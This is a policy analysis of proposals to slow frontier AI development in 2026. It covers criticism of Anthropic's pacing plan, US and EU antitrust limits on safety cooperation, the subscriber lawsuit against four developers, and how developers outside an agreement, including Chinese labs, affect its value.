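The most common complaint is that Amodei wants to restrain a race his own company is winning. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that hindered the company. Anthropic was also preparing for a public share sale, which raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. Rules that require what a company already does will cost that company less than they cost its competitors.

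O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that everyone he knows who signed the July letter was sincere. This is probably true, but it does not answer Karpf, who worries about what commercial pressure does to sincere people. A real cost to Anthropic would be better evidence. The company's share prospectus disclosed in late October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, according to Freedom Bunker. Critics on social media later suspected that Anthropic had missed its training schedule and was calling the delay restraint. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so the disclosure supports Anthropic's account of its reasons, but it does not show how much the delay cost.

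Karpf would prefer the government to use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Amodei's proposed law would keep that liability and add government or licensed testers who could block Anthropic's own models. Much of Karpf's objection to self-regulation would no longer apply if Congress passed the law in that form, but he would have been largely right if it passed only the parts that Anthropic already follows.

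Other critics think pacing is too weak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Responding to the November essay, Mowshowitz wrote that a company could meet requirements for risk reports and audits without becoming safer, unless somebody had the power to reject bad ones. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead, but that reason would not apply if they had paused too.

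Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, partly answers the complaint about weakness. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means giving developers as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, so a two-week pause can be enough in one case and a six-month pause too short in another. But somebody has to set the standard and decide when a company has met it, and so far each company has decided for itself.

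Sceptics also doubt that anyone could verify a slowdown. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as Freedom Bunker reports. Rivals must therefore rely on METR's judgement. Still, an evaluator needs much less evidence to confirm a narrow promise, such as a halted run or the 14-day wait, than to estimate the rate of progress.

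The last objection is that slower progress would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei takes this seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 20 million deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

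Support for the delay should therefore depend on how much an extra year would reduce that risk. Amodei thinks it would reduce the risk greatly, which would justify the delay, but someone who thinks it would make no difference should oppose it. A waiting period that covers only the development of new AI models would delay fewer benefits than a pause in releases, because medical researchers could use the newest model at once.

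### What had changed by December 2026

By early December, no group of developers had agreed to limit the pace of development. Companies had made the changes individually. OpenAI had paused some training twice, cancelled one model and begun to publish its perplexity scores. Anthropic had delayed its next model and introduced the 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period it recommends for everyone.

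Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, defended the company's releases, telling CNBC that it had "called for pacing, not pausing". That is consistent with the essay, but METR's finding suggests that development at Anthropic was speeding up during the autumn. Anthropic's January decision on whether to begin pretraining its next model will be an early test of how much its own conditions can slow it.

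## Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Developers slowed down separately in 2026. If they had agreed to slow down, they might have broken US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors to limit competition. The legal risk depends heavily on what they agree to do. Companies can warn each other about a jailbreak with little risk, but a joint limit on training would look a lot like a cartel's production quota.

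### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate parties. Anthropic could therefore postpone training its next model without violating it, and OpenAI could do the same a week later if it decided independently. But an agreement does not have to be written, and a court can infer one from what companies said and did.

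Courts judge agreements in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without examining its effects. This rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, the division of customers and "naked" limits on output, meaning limits whose only purpose is to reduce competition. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, which requires them to show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can try to show that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

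Holland & Knight thinks the legal test a court applies would decide whether a pacing agreement is lawful. The firm also expects the form of the agreement to matter. A court would view a promise to jointly slow capability development very differently from a promise to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an agreement among developers made the service 5% less valuable for a year. Their losses would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Any one of the companies might have to pay all of it, because each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the damage.

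### What the Supreme Court made of a safety argument

The closest precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer, so customers could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap, hurried work and make buildings and bridges dangerous. The argument for a pacing agreement is much the same, except that it concerns competition over release dates rather than fees.

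The Court rejected the society's argument without deciding whether the engineers were right about the danger. The rule of reason allows companies to argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is unreasonable. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition makes its products unsafe should ask Congress for an exemption.

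Good motives have not helped much in later cases either. In 1990 the Court held that it was per se illegal for lawyers in Washington, DC, to jointly refuse to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' pay, even though the low pay may well have harmed the defendants.

The engineers' case still leaves developers some room to cooperate on safety. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and it noted that the society's ban covered simple jobs as well as complicated ones. Developers could argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves and that common tests help them compare models, which is a benefit to competition. A reduction in accidents among people who never bought the product would be harder to count as such a benefit. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may bar agencies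 and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). American universities had agreed through their sports association to limit how many football games were televised, and no team could appear more than six times in two years. The Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids. It still applied the rule of reason, because a football league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but it struck down the television plan. AI developers would have trouble getting even rule-of-reason review, since each of them can build and sell models without agreeing on anything with the others.

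### Five agreements, from least to most exposed

No court is known to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so this order is inferred from older cases and official guidance for other industries.

| Agreement | Reason for its place | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability reports | Helps each company repair its products without restricting what it sells | Adding prices, release dates or product plans |
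| Common test methods | Help customers compare models; each company decides what to do about the results | Tests that favour their authors' own models |
| A common minimum of safeguards before release | Restricts what companies may sell, but they can still choose their own dates and compete to exceed the minimum | A minimum that small rivals cannot afford, or a promise not to exceed it |
| A joint delay of a release | Keeps a product from customers, though only for a time | No specific danger to repair, or no end date |
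| A joint cap on training compute | Limits a basic input to every future model | A long or indefinite cap that the companies enforce themselves |

Sharing vulnerability reports has the best official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A 2015 law went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but it was set to lapse after ten years unless renewed. The law also fits some AI warnings poorly because they concern threats to people rather than to a computer system, such as a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon.

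The main danger with test methods is that companies use a standard to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipes, so they recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code, citing toxic fumes. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld the steel makers' liability even though they had followed the association's rules. An AI test that only the largest developers could afford to run would invite a similar complaint.

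A shared minimum set of safeguards is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose four developers agree not to release a model until outside testers have spent 1,000 hours attacking it. Each developer can still finish sooner by hiring more testers, so the agreement resembles an ordinary product standard. But if they choose a requirement they all know nobody can meet before spring, they have in effect agreed not to release a model before then.

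The government has challenged a joint delay before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control equipment and install it only on set dates. The carmakers denied this but accepted a court order against such agreements. Unlike their alleged delay, which made cars dirtier, a delay by AI developers would be meant to make models safer, but after the engineers' case it is doubtful how much that difference would help in court.

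An agreement to delay a release is most likely to be lawful when it is a minor part of some other lawful project. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* explains that the law permits some restraints that are "subordinate" and "reasonably necessary" to a legitimate collaboration. For example, two developers might jointly repair a flaw in a testing tool they both use, and agree not to release models that depend on it for the ten days the repair takes. An open-ended pause that the companies could extend would not fit this description.

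An offer to rivals can lead to antitrust enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors on a call how Valassis would end a price war if its only rival responded in kind. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although it did not claim that the rival had agreed. A developer that announces "We will pause if the others pause" makes the same kind of offer, though about safety rather than prices. A promise to match rivals' safeguards is probably less risky because it does not invite them to sell less.

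### Partial protections

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of their agreement owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. In the chatbot example, the award would fall from $360 million to $120 million. A joint laboratory that studied how models deceive people could qualify. But Holland & Knight describe the protection as partial, and the Act excludes most agreements about what members may sell or what other research they may do, so it would do little to protect a cap on training.

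Since 2004 the Act has also covered bodies that write standards, if their process is open, balances different interests and allows appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled it.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department answers in a business review letter. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments for COVID-19, on the understanding that they would not exchange prices. Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026) report in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* that the department has revived the practice. A favourable letter describes only the department's intentions, so state governments and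 private plaintiffs can still sue.

The Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection, but only for agreements the president sponsors. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A pacing agreement could in theory receive the same protection, though President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

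Developers can also lobby together for a legal limit without breaking antitrust law. If Congress imposed one, complying with it would not be an agreement between competitors.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

For more than twenty years, companies that wanted to work with a competitor could consult guidelines the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' "safety zones", the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent groups could do comparable research.

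The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, quotes Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, as saying this had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update. As of early December, they were not known to have issued a replacement.

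The withdrawal of the federal guidelines matters less for a pacing agreement than for smaller projects. The safety zones never covered naked limits on output, and the leading developers together would almost certainly have exceeded the 20% market-share limit. But two companies that wanted to study a safety problem together lost worked examples that their lawyers could have applied. New federal guidelines would not bind the states, which also enforce antitrust law.

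### The lawsuit of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The fullest account of the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is Levine's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The suit's only claim, under Section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order ending the agreement.

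The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer. It treats the public replies of Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who called the essay the right path forward, as acceptances. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

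All this evidence comes from public statements and press reports. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint uses Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they meant to go ahead regardless. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to stop asking in public whether their cooperation is legal.

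The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They accept the need for slower development but call the companies' plan a "shortcut", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), an argument that closely follows the engineers' case. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

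The claimed harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for ongoing improvements, so if the companies agree to slow those improvements, subscribers get less for the same monthly fee. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede in the complaint that the alleged agreement had not yet affected products, since it was only days old.

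This is probably the weakest part of the case. A court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and the companies released many new models in the following weeks. METR's finding that development at Anthropic had sped up is also evidence against this part of the case. The terms of the alleged agreement are incomplete too, because the public replies did not specify a rate of progress, a date or a list of models.

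The case might still survive an early attempt to dismiss it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The alleged meetings are such facts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker, as it rests mostly on Musk's comment that "Dario is right". If the case continues, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which would be much better evidence of what the companies agreed. They might also present later pauses by individual companies as steps in a common plan, even though each company gave its own reasons.

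SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. As of early December, the court was not known to have ruled on whether the companies had made an agreement.

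The same four companies and Meta are also being sued for developing AI too fast. On 12 November, a group of non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop them from developing more advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The two cases do not conflict legally, because companies that stopped under a court order would be obeying the court rather than an agreement with each other.

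### The argument against Project Glasswing

Critics have also applied Section 1 to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to aicentral, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the programme could violate the Act. Its members share sensitive technical information and gained exclusive access to a model far stronger than any sold to the public. The analysis added that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

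The partners include competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both sell security software. A smaller security company without access would have been at a disadvantage in the spring of 2026. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, so they gain if it does well. Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

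But a company can normally choose its own customers, and Anthropic could have restricted access without consulting anybody. The antitrust case would be much stronger if the partners had helped decide which of their rivals to exclude, and there is no public evidence that they did. Most of the exclusion lasted only about two months, and the partners spent that time finding flaws in software that other people use. That would be a good defence under the rule of reason.

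aicentral goes further and describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committed to common capability thresholds. This overstates how much they have agreed, since each company still sets its own thresholds.

### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. They may partly have been addressing different things. Altman was discussing how to give the public confidence in safety, which companies can do largely through tests and outside evaluators, whereas Amodei's plan also includes joint limits on the rate of progress.

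A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because neither agency can take away other people's right to sue. Only Congress could do that, and there is little sign that it will. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed protection for information sharing and sought to include it in the annual defence bill. Their proposal would cover the kind of cooperation that carries the least legal risk, but not joint delays or compute caps.

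Officials from both parties doubt that an exemption is necessary. Ferguson said asking for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the companies' sincerity. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq reports that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern.

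The antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, mostly held a similar view, opposing a formal exemption but supporting official guidance or review letters as useful. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

The harshest critics call the request for an antitrust waiver a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), for example, describe it as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The wording of a waiver matters more than the motives behind it, because motives are hard to prove and even a sincere company can profit from an exemption that keeps smaller rivals out. The phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" could cover both a warning about a stolen model and a discussion of next year's releases.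 A waiver would be easier to defend if it listed permitted subjects, expired after a year or two, and required a government official to attend and keep a public record.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, favors adapting existing arrangements for information sharing and joint research. This seems the more realistic approach for most cooperation. It would help less with a joint pause, which Felstead also lists as a possible form of collaboration, because those arrangements mostly leave companies free to compete on what they sell.

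### European competition law

Developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits agreements to "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that companies can be fined for agreeing on the quality of their products, even if they don't fix prices. Article 101 does allow an agreement that promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects, generally if the competitors in them have no more than 25% of the market. Developers could argue that safer models count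 as progress, but to justify a joint delay they would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The EU's top antitrust official seems sceptical, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### How much the law holds cooperation back

Antitrust law itself blocks little of what developers have tried so far. Without an exemption, they have exchanged jailbreaks, tested each other's models, drafted a common scale for rating attacks and begun to plan a standards body. The law is, however, a serious obstacle to joint delays and compute caps, which are the agreements that would do most to relieve competitive pressure.

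Uncertainty about antitrust law probably affects a wider range of cooperation. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even when their fears are unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance as early as 2024. This uncertainty may also help explain why the Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to prepare their information-sharing agreement, though antitrust was only one of the subjects they had to settle.

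Antitrust law cannot explain why companies share so little of what they legally could. They could publish more about their own accidents or give evaluators wider access without any agreement with a competitor. Even with an antitrust waiver, companies would have to decide what to limit and who would check those limits.

The companies could reduce the uncertainty by writing down a specific agreement, such as a common set of minimum safeguards, and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. None of them is publicly known to have done so.

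## Developers who stay outside an agreement

An agreement binds only the companies that join it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had full legal protection and slowed down together, Meta, Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer could still carry on as before. They would also have more reason to hurry, because the leaders would be easier to catch.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months of normal-speed development ahead of their nearest outside rival. If they halve their pace and the rival continues at normal speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after twelve months.

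By then the group has done six months' worth of development in a year, so it has delayed itself by six months, the size of its original lead. The total delay would be the same at any reduced speed, though a complete stop would use up the lead in 6 months and slowing by a quarter would take 24. Once the lead is gone, the outsider sets the pace. Amodei accepts this limit in his September essay, warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

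An outsider that trains its models on the leaders' outputs is less of a threat, because it slows down when the leaders do. The table assumes that progress from copying falls at the same rate as the leaders' releases.

| What the leaders do | Where the outsider's progress comes from | Outsider's progress per month | When the lead runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all development | Its own research | 1 | After 12 months |
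| Halve all development | Half research, half copying | 0.75 | After 24 months |
| Halve all development | Copying only | 0.5 | Never |
| Halve releases only | Its own research | 1 | After 12 months for public models; never for internal ones |
| Halve releases only | Copying only | 0.5 | Never; the internal lead doubles to 12 months within a year |

In the second case, the outsider would catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, because it would have nothing left to copy and its own research would only match their reduced pace.

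Slowing releases but not development protects the leaders' technical advantage, but it gives up much of the safety benefit. After a year, each leader would have an internal model six months ahead of anything it sold, and that model could still cause accidents during tests. Customers might also leave. Some experts thought that June's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6 had increased demand for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, GLM-5.2 overtook Anthropic's models in usage. It also cost about a sixth as much as the leading American models, so the restrictions were probably only part of the reason.

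### The gap between American and Chinese models

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Raschka took Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests and looked for the first public closed model to reach it, which was Claude Fable 5.1. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

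Other measurements mostly give a larger gap.

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, Epoch AI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

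The choice of tests explains some of the difference. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of the time, while CAISI thought it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the gap has widened on CAISI's tests but stayed roughly constant on those of the research firm Artificial Analysis. Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on those tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public questions, perhaps without meaning to. Kimi's 93 days could therefore understate the gap, and the leaders also have internal models that none of these comparisons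 include.

Three to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of American companies' lead over Chinese developers. At half speed, American companies would use up a three-month lead in 6 months and a nine-month lead in 18. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but an agreement among American companies alone could delay the frontier by only three to nine months before a Chinese developer took the lead. To gain more time, American companies would have to widen their lead first or persuade Chinese developers to slow down as well.

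American companies could slow down for a much shorter time if Chinese developers' progress does not depend on distillation, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it does. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated in November that stronger defences against distillation, together with tighter limits on renting advanced chips, could widen the gap from between three and six months to as much as nine. This forecast does not separate the effects of the two measures. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to chips, while several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

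### Who has stayed out

Different companies have stayed outside different agreements. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord in September 2026 but not the Paris Call in November. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, and Amazon signed neither. None of the four appears to have given a public reason for not signing.

Their other actions offer some clues. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where executives agreed the Accord. Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI examine early versions of its models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. That is more demanding outside scrutiny than the Accord's, so Microsoft's absence from the Accord probably did not mean that it opposed oversight. Meta's absence from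 the Paris Call fits its general preference for letting each company manage its own safety. Google's absence is harder to explain, because the company is helping to plan an industry standards body.

Companies have been more open about their objections to the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation.

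No Chinese developer has signed either White House pledge or the Paris Call, or joined the Frontier Model Forum. Their absence from the White House pledges is weak evidence of their views, because those pledges came out of meetings between the US government and companies working in America. The Paris Call, by contrast, remains open to new signatories, as BetaKit notes. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has signed it.

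### What Zuckerberg and Huang want

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has opposed new oversight more than once. In May 2026, he and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, played a key role in persuading President Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The plan collapsed hours before the signing. Trump may not have needed much persuading, as a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

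In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each called Trump to object to a proposed industry self-regulator, as Aditya Sinha recounts in The New Indian Express. They argued that it would entrench the three leading developers. A month later, Meta's Zuckerberg became the main author of the Accord. He had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

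Both men accept common principles if each company applies them to itself, but they oppose giving an outside body the power to judge whether companies have done so. Huang also does not object to a company using a rival's models to improve its own. When CNBC asked him whether this amounted to robbery, he replied, "That's called competition", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

They have clear commercial reasons for these views. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers, and Meta would have to meet standards that three of its rivals had written. But their warning about entrenchment could still be right.

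### Whether common rules protect the leaders

The bluntest version of this accusation comes from a columnist in The American Conservative, who argues that pacing would create a cartel because only established companies could afford the rules, and suspects that open-weight models are the real target. A slower race would also let the leaders spend less on training without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. The column compares this to a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Swope's plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, so an exemption for small firms does not prove that a scheme is harmless.

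The argument is stronger when it does not depend on anyone's motives. Suppose that outside testing, security and legal work cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million. Some rules, such as a duty to monitor all use or withdraw a dangerous model, are impossible for open-weight developers to meet at any price. The leading developers also have the most experience with safety tests, so a standards body will probably adopt tests that suit their products. Sinha adds that requiring a certificate for each new level of capability may keep companies in the order they held when the rule began.

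The usual reply is to apply the rules only above a threshold, as California's SB 53 does for most of its duties. The planned standards authority would also leave out Meta and many open-model developers at first. But 李 reports that the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. A company could stay exempt for years and then face rules its competitors had written without its input.

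Open membership would help with that problem if members had real influence. Hugging Face and Mistral AI both signed the Paris Call, which suggests that common rules can attract developers of open models. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because the Call has no penalties and signing it places little burden on developers.

Exemptions also conflict with the purpose of the rules. Z.ai is much smaller than the American leaders, yet its GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building working attacks. An exemption based on revenue could easily excuse a company like that from the rules. A threshold based on tested capability would cover it, and a government could pay for a small company's tests so that the cost did not drive it out of business. That would answer the complaint about cost, but it would not help an open-weight developer that cannot withdraw what it has published.

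Sinha points out another weakness in the charge of capture. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and companies do not usually control a government that is punishing them. The most powerful opponents of the planned authority, Meta and Nvidia, are among the richest companies in the world, not small firms in need of protection.

### Ways to bring outsiders in

| Method | Developers it can reach | Developers it misses |
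|---|---|---|
| National law | Those that train or sell models in the country | Those that publish weights from abroad |
| Government purchasing rules | Those that want public contracts | Those that sell only to consumers or give models away |
| Terms set by cloud and chip suppliers | Those that rent computing power or buy chips from a participating supplier | Those with other suppliers |
| Export controls | Those that need American technology | Those that can use domestic chips |

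A law is the most direct way to deal with developers who stay outside an agreement. Amodei prefers regulating all American frontier companies because this would cover those that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. Such a law would apply to Meta, Amazon and xAI at once, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights on a foreign server.

Government purchasing rules could take effect sooner. The US government already requires many cloud services to pass a security review, called FedRAMP, before federal agencies can use them. A similar rule could require an independent safety audit of any model an agency buys. Microsoft and Amazon sell to the government, so they would have a reason to accept an audit even though they did not sign the Accord.

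Cloud companies could likewise refuse to host large training runs unless the customer met a minimum standard. Each could adopt such a rule alone, but if Amazon, Google and Microsoft adopted it together, a developer they turned away might sue them for an illegal boycott, especially since all three also sell AI models. Nvidia could attach similar conditions to its chips, but Huang's opposition to oversight makes that unlikely.

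Export controls slow outsiders down without requiring them to be careful. If controls cut an independent rival's pace by a quarter, developers who slowed to half speed would keep a six-month lead for 24 months instead of 12. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules in 2026 on how foreign data centres may rent computing power to Chinese companies. But Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so the controls may become less effective.

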